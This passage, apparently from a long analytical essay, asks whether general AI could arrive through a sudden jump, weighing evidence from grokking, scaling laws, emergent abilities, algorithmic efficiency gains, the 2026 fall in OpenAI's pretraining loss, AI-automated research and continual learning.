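The network developed the general method over 8,000 epochs while its test results stayed flat. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorized solution added noise to the answers for unseen pairs, which drowned out the general method. Test results jumped when the network discarded what it had memorized.

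Weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, drove this change. It favours the general method, which works with smaller parameters than memorizing thousands of answers requires. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar. But Power and colleagues' network grokked division without weight decay, so it can't be the only cause.

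This is good evidence that a sudden jump in a score can have a gradual cause, but it would not have helped anyone watching the training live. Nanda and colleagues learned which five frequencies mattered by studying the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come. The total size of the parameters fell smoothly beforehand, and anyone could have tracked it, but they could not have told from that decline that the network was about to learn addition.

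Researchers can also look inside a network and miss the method it uses. Earlier analyses of networks that had grokked modular multiplication found a confusing mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this was because the analyses used a mathematical tool suited to addition. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of a single base, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. With a tool suited to multiplication, the network's method looks nearly as tidy as the one for addition. A measure that works for one network may not work for the next, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings produce different circuits even for the same task.

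### Grokking in larger models

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and outside neural networks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in networks that learned from images, text and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression, which fits a straight line or plane to data. These results suggest that grokking depends largely on how a system is trained and is a poor sign of a leap in understanding.

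Unlike Power's networks, language models see most of their training data about once, so they have less opportunity to memorize it and then keep training on it. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten pretraining snapshots of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They compared the loss on groups of training texts with the model's accuracy on similar test questions in mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge. Accuracy often rose well after the loss on the related texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for harder material. The timing differed between groups, so the model as a whole had no single moment of grokking.

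OLMoE sends each piece of text through only some of its parts, and Li and colleagues tracked which ones. After the loss had levelled off, different texts increasingly took similar routes, as if the model were learning methods that worked for many texts. The similarity of the routes closely followed test results and could be measured without test questions, so it is closer than Nanda's measure to a warning that could be used during training.

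The evidence for sudden learning here is weaker than the evidence for delay. Li and colleagues grouped test questions by the point after which the model always answered them correctly. Grouping them this way makes each group's accuracy rise steeply even if the model as a whole learned gradually.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) similarly finds that a model goes through many breakthroughs in training, but most of them disappear when researchers average the loss over all the data into one curve. If a model learned each of a thousand skills suddenly but at different times, and each skill accounted for a thousandth of the loss, the total loss would appear to fall smoothly.

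### Scaling laws for pretraining loss

That smooth slope is the main evidence for the smooth view. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted unseen text. When only one factor limits a model, its loss L follows

L = (N₀/N)^0.076 for the number of parameters N

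L = (D₀/D)^0.095 for the amount of data D

L = (C₀/C)^0.050 for training computation C, used in the best way

where N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation, because 2 to the power of 1/0.050 is 2²⁰.

Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Larger models also needed less data to reach the same loss, and this sample efficiency improved gradually with size. Kaplan and colleagues saw none of the bumps in these curves that one might expect if generalization depended on a few sudden discoveries.

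*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) partly explains this pattern. It predicts the exponent for data from two properties of the text: how quickly the connection between two words weakens with distance, and how much easier the next word becomes to predict with more context. The predictions closely matched experiments on two collections of text. On this account, loss falls smoothly because language contains patterns of many lengths, and models gradually learn the longer ones as they get more data.

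However, a scaling law describes what happens when developers enlarge a model without changing the method, so it can't rule out a new method that does much better. The rate at which loss falls can also change. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Loss can fall smoothly while a particular skill seems to appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones don't, and extrapolating the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, and sums with four or five digits required 175 billion parameters.

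One of their cases bears on the claim that scaling won't close a gap. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that its design was the cause and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and several times as much training computation, so the improvement came from scale and didn't require a new design.

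Some techniques are emergent as well. Prompting a model to reason step by step helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, so anyone who tried it on a small model would have judged it useless. A defender of the jump view could cite this as some support, because an idea that fails on small models can work immediately on a large one.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of this suddenness comes from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is correct. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

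| p per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The first two columns improve steadily, but the last goes from near failure to near success. At p = 0.50 the model gets only one whole answer in a thousand right, so it would probably score zero on a test with 100 questions.

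Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used many more questions, even the smallest models beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities came from two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. The latter gives credit only if the model's top choice is right. The emergent abilities of Google's LaMDA models disappeared when the researchers scored the probabilities the models gave to each option. Schaeffer and colleagues also used equally strict scoring to create apparent emergence in image networks, where nobody had reported it.

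This is convincing for many of the published graphs, and it also applies to ARC-AGI-1 and 2, where one wrong cell makes the whole grid count as wrong. But it doesn't explain why p rises so fast. When p rises from 0.80 to 0.99, the loss per token falls from 0.22 to 0.01, a factor of 22. At the average rate in Kaplan and colleagues' law, that would take more than 10¹⁷ times as many parameters. GPT-3 learned to add within a tiny fraction of that range, so its loss on arithmetic must have fallen much faster than its loss on ordinary text.

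### Why smooth loss does not guarantee smooth abilities

Average loss can miss an improvement like that because arithmetic is a very small share of the training text. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* that average loss also ignores which answer the model ranks first. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.28 and a wrong one 0.30. If it always picks the most likely token, it always fails. After a little more training, the probabilities are 0.31 and 0.28, and it always succeeds, although the loss on that token has fallen by only 8%.

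Some abilities appear only once a model's loss falls below a certain level. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with up to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and school mathematics in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance level until loss fell to about 2.2, then improved.

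Du and colleagues repeated the test on the exam questions with continuous measures, such as the probability the model gave to the correct option, and found the same threshold. This is a serious problem for the claim that all emergence comes from how answers are scored. The threshold, a loss of 2.2, applies only to their training text and their way of splitting it into tokens, so it can't serve as a general warning line. Scores also rose gradually, rather than jumping, once the loss fell below it. Still, a forecaster who had seen only models with losses above 2.2 would have had no reason to expect the improvement.

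Chance in training can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of copies of small transformers that differed only in their random starting point. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the copies split into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between. The share of copies that succeeded rose gradually with network size. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a measure based on loss.

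A company that trains one large model per generation sees only one draw from this distribution. If the chance of learning some skill rises from 20% to 50% to 80% over three generations, the company may see two failures and then a success, and conclude that the third model crossed a threshold. Zhao and colleagues did find a real threshold, but at a much smaller model size. No network with fewer than three layers learned to add the longer numbers, while some three-layer networks did, at sizes where most copies still failed.

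They found the same split in Qwen2.5, an open language model, after resetting part of it 80 times and retraining the resulting copies on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 5% exam questions, nearly every copy scored about zero. With 10%, the copies split into two groups, and above 20%, they all did at least about as well as guessing. The copies had mostly learned to answer in the required multiple-choice format, so a jump in an exam score may involve little new knowledge. Learning the format doesn't explain all of Du and colleagues' results, since one of the tests that improved from the start had a similar format.

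A model's score can therefore fail to track its loss for several reasons, and better scoring methods remove only some of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, also says that the choice of metric explains some cases of emergence but not all. It leaves open which sudden changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

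### Predicting abilities in advance

Attempts to forecast abilities have a mixed record, though forecasting should be possible if abilities have gradual causes. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which earlier researchers had tried to predict scores from loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to show a pattern, or suddenly improved.

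Most of those irregularities don't support the jump view, because a noisy score isn't a sudden improvement. Small details of the test also affected the results. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which training data looked better.

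Newer methods forecast more accurately. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a network to forecast a model's accuracy from its earlier scores and its loss on individual tokens. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports accurate predictions for two Llama 2 models from their training computation and the amount of text in the prompt. Both methods benefit from scores that have already started to change, so they are probably less useful for predicting an ability that no model has yet shown, which is the case that matters most for whether general AI could arrive suddenly.

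Loss is still useful for estimating how strong a model will be once pretraining ends, and Kaplan recommends it for this. But it would not have predicted o3's strength, because o3 had about the same loss as GPT-4o.

### When only complete success counts

Even if the scoring method creates the jump, it may still be the right method. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, explains that exact-match scoring treats a sum that is off by one digit as no better than one that is off by a billion digits. This discards information that would help researchers study how models learn, but someone paying a bill needs the exact sum. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that whether emergence is a mirage depends partly on what counts as mastering the task.

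The effect grows with the length of the work. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of jobs. At 99.9% it finishes 90%. The customer sees a tool go from failing most of the time to usually working, while the developer sees the error rate fall from 1% to 0.1%. The Transcript Desk attributes the recent feeling of sudden progress to a change like this, in which reliability passed the point where tools become useful. Willison's "invisible capability line" in programming fits the same description.

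This reply is strong for economic effects. An AI that can do a whole job without supervision is worth far more than one that needs somebody to check every step, and a small gain in reliability could make the difference. The reply gives less support to step 5 of the argument for a jump, which concerns ability. The gain in usefulness could also be predictable. A developer who has watched p rise from 0.80 to 0.90 can calculate how often ten-token answers will be correct at 0.99.

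The Stanford article has a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", which goes further than the evidence supports. Schaeffer and colleagues knew what to measure because the answer to a sum consists of digits they could mark separately. Nobody knows the equivalent of p for learning an unfamiliar job or deciding which research question is worth asking.

### A change in kind without a new algorithm

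Grokking weakens the link between the first two steps of the argument. The network first memorized a list of answers and later learned a method that worked for every pair of numbers, which is a difference in kind. From epoch 5,000, that change took only another 9,000 epochs of the same training on the same data. Yet a researcher who tested the network at epoch 5,000 could reasonably have reported that it didn't generalize at all and needed a new learning algorithm. So even if people and AI systems differ in kind, scaling might still close the gap.

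Grokking also doesn't prove that scaling will close the generalization gap. Addition has a compact solution that this network could represent, but a similar network failed to generalize on x³ + xy² + y even when trained on nearly all the data. Nobody knows which of these two problems human generalization is more like.

Nanda's experiment also gives the jump view some support. niplav's comparison with an unfinished computer program fits the middle of the experiment fairly well, because a half-built method barely helped on unseen pairs. People who followed only the test score would have had no warning that it was about to rise. The same could happen with a large model if its developers track the wrong measure, or if they track the right one and don't publish it.

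But a network that learns one task can improve suddenly in a way that a general system probably can't. Modular addition depends on a single method, so the whole score changes when that method takes over. A language model learns thousands of skills at different times, so their separate jumps mostly average out. For general ability to jump, a great many skills would have to depend on one mechanism that develops late. The obvious candidate is the ability to learn new tasks efficiently, but when GPT-6 Astra suddenly got much better at learning unfamiliar games, its scores on broad indices rose by six points at most.

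## How large a jump new algorithms have given

According to step 4, any new idea that general AI needs will work nearly as soon as somebody finds it. The best precedent in language modelling is the change from recurrent networks to transformers. Researchers have measured the gain from that change, and it was large. But transformers built on a weaker version of the idea from three years earlier, and the gain kept growing for years as developers trained bigger models.

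### From recurrent networks to transformers

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a running summary, a fixed-length list of numbers, after each word. Before 2017 most language models were recurrent networks, usually long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which have extra parts that control what the summary keeps. To translate a sentence, one network compressed the whole sentence into such a summary and a second network wrote the translation from it, which worked least well for long sentences.

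In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added a mechanism called attention to a translation network. Before writing each word of the translation, the network took a weighted average of its representations of the words in the original sentence, with more weight on the most relevant ones. On a test of English-to-French translation, attention raised the network's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100, from 17.8 to 26.8. An older system that translated without a neural network scored 33.3.

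Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017. It kept the attention mechanism of earlier translation models but dropped their recurrence, so it can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics processors. On English-to-German translation it scored 28.4 BLEU, about two points above the previous best. GPT-3 showed in 2020 what a very large transformer could do, and ChatGPT followed in late 2022, eight years after attention was introduced.

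*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison in which the transformer matched a 2014 translation network with 61 times less computation. The older network had no attention, so the 61-fold reduction reflects three years of ideas. This counts against niplav's comparison with an unfinished program, because the half-finished version of the transformer was already useful.

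### How fast algorithms improve

The usual measure of an algorithm's value is its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computation the old method would need to match the new one. Ho and colleagues estimated the overall rate of such gains from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, using their results on standard collections of text. They took the scaling law for parameters N and data D and assumed that both count for more each year, because of better methods:

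effective N = N · e^(a × years)

effective D = D · e^(b × years)

Fitting a and b to the data gives an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over 2014 to 2023, that compounds to a gain of about 22,000 times, though Ho and colleagues warn that they never directly observed a gain that large. Developers increased the computation itself about a million-fold during the same years, so scaling contributed more than new algorithms did.

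They then gave transformers their own term in the formula and found a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. At one halving every 8.4 months, a gain of 7.2 equals two years of algorithmic progress, and even the top of the interval equals only about four. They also checked whether progress sped up after particular years. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017, but using neighbouring years as the cutoff showed little difference, so they found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up.

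At their rate, ten years of progress is 14 halvings, or about a 20,000-fold gain. To produce a ten-year discontinuity, one idea would have to be worth nearly as much as all the progress in language-model algorithms from 2014 to 2023.

A jump that large isn't absurd, because people learn language from at least fifty thousand times fewer words than leading models. An algorithm that learned as efficiently, with a model of the same size and the same computation per word, would need fifty thousand times less computation. That equals about 11 years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate. The jump view depends on an idea that brings a gain of that size, thousands of times larger than their central estimate of the gain from the transformer.

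### A few changes that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues' formula gives the transformer almost the same advantage at every scale, 6.6 times at 10²² operations and 7.2 times at 10²⁵. Versions of their formula in which the exponents change over time fit the data about as well. To find out which version is right, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained models of the old and new designs with up to 29 million parameters.

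Researchers began with a small modern transformer and swapped its parts, one at a time, for older versions. Most of the newer parts improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains together gives a prediction that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

Next they trained each design at a range of sizes and measured how quickly its loss fell with computation C. After subtracting 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, they found

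LSTM: loss ∝ C^−0.067

transformer with older parts: loss ∝ C^−0.089

modern transformer: loss ∝ C^−0.093

The LSTM's loss falls more slowly, so the transformer's advantage widens as computation grows. Later refinements to the transformer hardly changed the slope. Extended to the computation of a notable model in 2023, the curves give these gains:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain in 2023 |
|---|---|
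| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

Measured in doublings, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain. The gain in the second row didn't require a new kind of network. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of their extra computation on more parameters, but DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed in 2022 that parameters and data should grow together.

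The ranking is much more certain than the numbers. The largest experiments used tens of thousands of times less computation than the 2023 models. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the slopes by a quarter in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they spent on transformers. On the other hand, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers tend to do relatively better on longer texts.

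By one calculation, the transformer was a discontinuity. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it multiplied efficiency by about 77 at the scale of 2017 models. The other advances on their list together multiplied efficiency by about 9.5 over 11 years, or 23% a year. At that pace, a 77-fold gain would take 21 years. They conclude that algorithmic progress is more "punctuated" than smooth, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. This is the best support in the record for step 4.

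The jump was smaller than this comparison suggests, for two reasons. First, the comparison is with an LSTM without attention, so the transformer's measured gain includes the gain from attention, which dates from 2014. Published models of the time also had other refinements, which may partly explain why Ho and colleagues got a much lower figure. Second, developers were increasing computation about fourfold a year. A model's ability depends on both computation and algorithms, which together gave roughly a fivefold gain each year. At that rate, a factor of 77 is less than three years of progress in what the best models could do, although it is 21 years of progress in algorithms alone.

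### When two curves cross

A method with a steeper curve can look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small tests. Take an old method whose loss is C^−0.05 and a new one whose loss is C^−0.06. Here C is computation measured from the point where they tie, so C = 1,000 means a thousand times more computation than at the tie. To match the new method, the old one needs an amount of computation X such that

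X^−0.05 = C^−0.06

so X = C^1.2, and the compute-equivalent gain is X / C = C^0.2.

| C | Old loss | New loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.41 | 1.51 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 16 |

A team that tested the new method at a thousandth of the tie point would find it four times less efficient and would probably drop it. At C = 1,000 it is a good idea among many. At a million it is worth more than all the small improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested put together. (They define the gain slightly differently, holding the old method's computation fixed instead of the new one's. The same two curves then give C^(1/6), or 10 at a million.)

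Gains of this kind can also make progress look faster than it is. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, is about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any scale. But its advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, only because developers keep using more computation. Someone who used the LSTM as the baseline would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress for years, even if nobody developed a new algorithm in that time.

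The example supports the best argument for expecting a jump despite the transformer's slow rise. In 2017 nobody could train at a much larger scale right away because the hardware didn't exist, and the transformer's advantage took six years to grow from about 77 to 352. The data centers now exist, so a company that found an algorithm with a steeper scaling curve in small experiments could train at a million times that scale fairly soon, and the whole gain would appear in one generation of models.

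A gain of 16 is still under three years of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate. A gain of 20,000 at C = 1,000,000 would require an exponent of about 0.086 instead of 0.06. In the example, the gain would then grow as C^0.72, compared with about C^0.39 for the change from LSTMs to transformers. So an idea could produce a ten-year jump if it steepened the curve almost twice as much as the transformer did and kept that slope over a million-fold increase in computation.

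That last condition is hard to meet. Patel and Han argue that much of the research on models since 2019 went into making large training runs possible. As runs grew, training became unstable, memory ran out and communication between processors became too slow, and many of the best-known innovations solved one of those problems. A completely new method would probably have its own problems at scale, which small tests wouldn't reveal. Large developers can also try an idea at several sizes and extrapolate the results before paying for a big run, so they would usually foresee a steep improvement, though the public might not.

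### The 2026 fall in pretraining loss

The most dramatic recent change in a measure of this kind comes from OpenAI, which published the pretraining loss of 13 models, all measured on the same unseen code from its own codebase. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026), so it can be turned back into a typical probability. The losses below come from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026).

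| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

A 2022 chatbot and a system that does important mathematics differ by ten percentage points of probability, although later training and long reasoning also contributed to their difference in ability.

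Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data and found a sevenfold acceleration beginning in February 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend. Steady growth in computation can't explain the acceleration, because under a scaling law it should make the loss fall by less each year. Either OpenAI increased its computation much faster than before, or its methods improved, or both.

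To tell these explanations apart, we would need the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. Raschka would like to see that chart, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

A comment by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lends some support to gw's explanation that two years of delayed work arrived together. Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI also had spare computing power by then and used it for several larger training runs in quick succession. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, a very large model from early 2025, so part of the 2026 drop in loss only recovered a level OpenAI had already reached through sheer size.

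A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. With the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found for computation, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much computation. Over the roughly three and a half years after GPT-4, that is a little under threefold growth a year, less than the fourfold growth typical of notable models. The exponent comes from web text and could differ for code. But if it is even roughly right, the fall over the whole period can be explained without any extraordinary idea, though it is odd that the loss fell so little before 2026.

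The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and the models of 2024 and 2025 would look worse than they were. That would flatten the first part of the curve and make the second look steeper, but wouldn't explain the fall within 2026.

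Other companies' figures show a weaker change or none. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December 2026. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different test data, so their loss levels can't be compared.

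Techkoll reports that the trend in two broad measures of ability, Epoch AI's index and METR's own capability index, did not change in early 2026. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. OpenAI's models of 2024 and 2025 improved mainly by reasoning better at length, while their loss barely changed, and the models of 2026 improved more through better prediction. If that is right, one source of progress took over from another, and overall ability kept rising at about the same rate.

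This is a problem for step 5. Predicting unseen text is about as basic a skill as a language model has, yet a sevenfold acceleration in it produced no visible change in the broad indices.

### One idea or many

The 2026 drop seems to have come from many ideas and more computation. It continued over several models rather than arriving with one, Brockman described two years of research, and Anthropic's curve bent in the same direction. Efficiency gains have also accumulated outside the largest companies. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a training recipe that matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about 50 times less computation, at a cost of roughly half a million dollars. Magic credits improvements that it compounded over time. Together they gave nearly as large an efficiency gain as the transformer did in 2017, at least when measured against that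 one model.

Reasoning models are a better candidate for a single idea with a large effect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several kinds of curve on four measures, judging each curve by how well it predicted later results. On three measures, the curve that predicted best had a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared, followed by progress two to three times faster. The fourth, an index built from WeirdML's unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. The other three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so the change may be narrower than it looks. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation would, which equals a little over two years of algorithmic progress at Ho and colleagues' rate.

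Even this idea reached the leading companies at different times. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that was still active in late 2026, breaks Epoch AI's index down by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, the main effect of a major new idea was to double each company's rate of progress once, which gave the first company a lead of about a year.

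Gains from pretraining also seem to be separate from gains from everything else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open reasoning models with the same pretraining loss and found that their scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall. About half of the progress would therefore have continued if pretraining had not improved. A sudden advance in one half would produce a proportionally smaller jump in the total, unless it also improved the other half.

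### AI systems that do research

All these rates come from a period when people did nearly all the research. If AI systems take over much of it, a missing idea could arrive sooner. Outsiders can't easily establish how much AI systems already speed up research. METR studied the question in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

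Davidson, a researcher who models how AI might accelerate its own development, concludes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without running into a shortage of computers for experiments. He takes this as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely. He takes it as weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage could still come later.

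The doubling is open to doubt. nostalgebraist points out that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's similar acceleration in 2024, when they weren't good enough, so they may not explain Anthropic's either. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up, Decrypt reported. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate although AI wrote most of its production code. In late November, however, its chief technologist, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building newer AI was a major factor in recent gains.

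If automation does double the pace of progress, an idea that was ten years away would be five years away. But ordinary progress would also run twice as fast, so an idea worth four years of progress at the old rate would be worth only two at the new one, and would stand out less from the trend.

Automated researchers may also be better at finding some kinds of ideas than others. Patel and Han repeat an observation by Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training data look like ones an AI could find by testing one variation after another on small models. An AI searching this way would favour ideas that show gains immediately in small experiments. In the crossing-curves example, it would reject the new method at any scale below the point where the two methods tie, unless it also measured how quickly each method improves with scale, which takes larger experiments. Running a million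 copies of an AI researcher doesn't give a company a million times more computers for testing their ideas.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a burst of automated research in which ideas improve much faster than the supply of computation. Methods that need ever larger runs would then yield less than they did in the past, but he thinks this effect is small. In his hypothetical example, a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a gain of 3.3. If the company ran the new algorithms at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ operations, the old ones would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, a gain of 2.5, so most of the year's progress would remain.

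This is reasonable for ordinary progress, where a company compares one year's methods with the last, but less reassuring for an idea like the transformer, whose advantage grew more than fourfold in the six years after its publication. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach studied records from a public competition to train small language models quickly and found that algorithms improve about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. That is well below the 2.8-fold a year that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies for models in general.

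AI research could also cause a jump without any missing idea. Pachocki raises the possibility of an "avalanche" of pretraining advances by 2027, comparing it to mathematics, where AI settled many separate problems in a few months. Fourteen independent doublings of efficiency in a single year would amount to a ten-year discontinuity. But real improvements overlap. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the combined gain contained only about two thirds as many doublings as the separate gains added together. At that ratio, fourteen discoveries that would each double efficiency on their own would together multiply it by about 700 instead of 16,000, which is six to seven years of progress. A ten-year jump would require about 21 such discoveries in one year, and enough computers to test them all.

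## Continual learning: one breakthrough or many small ones

Compute-equivalent gain measures how much compute an algorithm saves in training a model, but training ends before customers start using the model. People keep learning after they start a job. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after training. In 2025 and 2026, it was the ability people most often named as missing from AI systems. In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel expected models to become far more valuable once somebody solved continual learning. Six months later, he argued that it would arrive gradually.

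### Context, notes and weights

Suppose an editor tells a model that its headlines are too long. The model could keep that correction in its context, in notes or in its weights.

A model's context is the text it can see while it answers. Models are good at in-context learning, which means picking up a task from instructions or examples in the context without changing their parameters. A correction given in the context works until the conversation ends. Software can keep the whole record for longer, but the record eventually becomes too long for the model to read.

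Notes last longer because the software around the model saves a line such as "prefers headlines under eight words" to a file and adds it to the context next time. Other copies of the model can read the same file. However, notes hold only what the model managed to put into words.

A developer can change the model's weights, or parameters, by training it further on the corrected headlines, so that it writes short ones without a reminder. Training can also teach habits that nobody can describe. But the same weights serve many tasks, so training on a new task can overwrite what the network learned for the old ones. Researchers identified this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Developers can reduce it by mixing old examples into the new training, or by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra ones.

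*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents, covers all these methods with one formula:

(new θ, new s) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the software stores outside them, e for the new experience, and U for the procedure that learns from it. If the weights are fixed, only s changes, but this still counts as continual learning if the system gets better at later work and keeps its earlier abilities. Patel doubts that changing s alone is enough.

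### Patel's case for a discontinuity

Patel (2025) spent perhaps a hundred hours building tools from language models for his podcast. The tools cleaned up transcripts, chose clips and helped write essays, and he rated them 5 out of 10. His human editors became extremely good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked. The models improved within a session after he rewrote a few of their paragraphs, but they lost what they had learned by the next session.

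He compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one try. At a student's first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next one. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became. Patel had seen a similar problem with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. It sometimes undid an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change.

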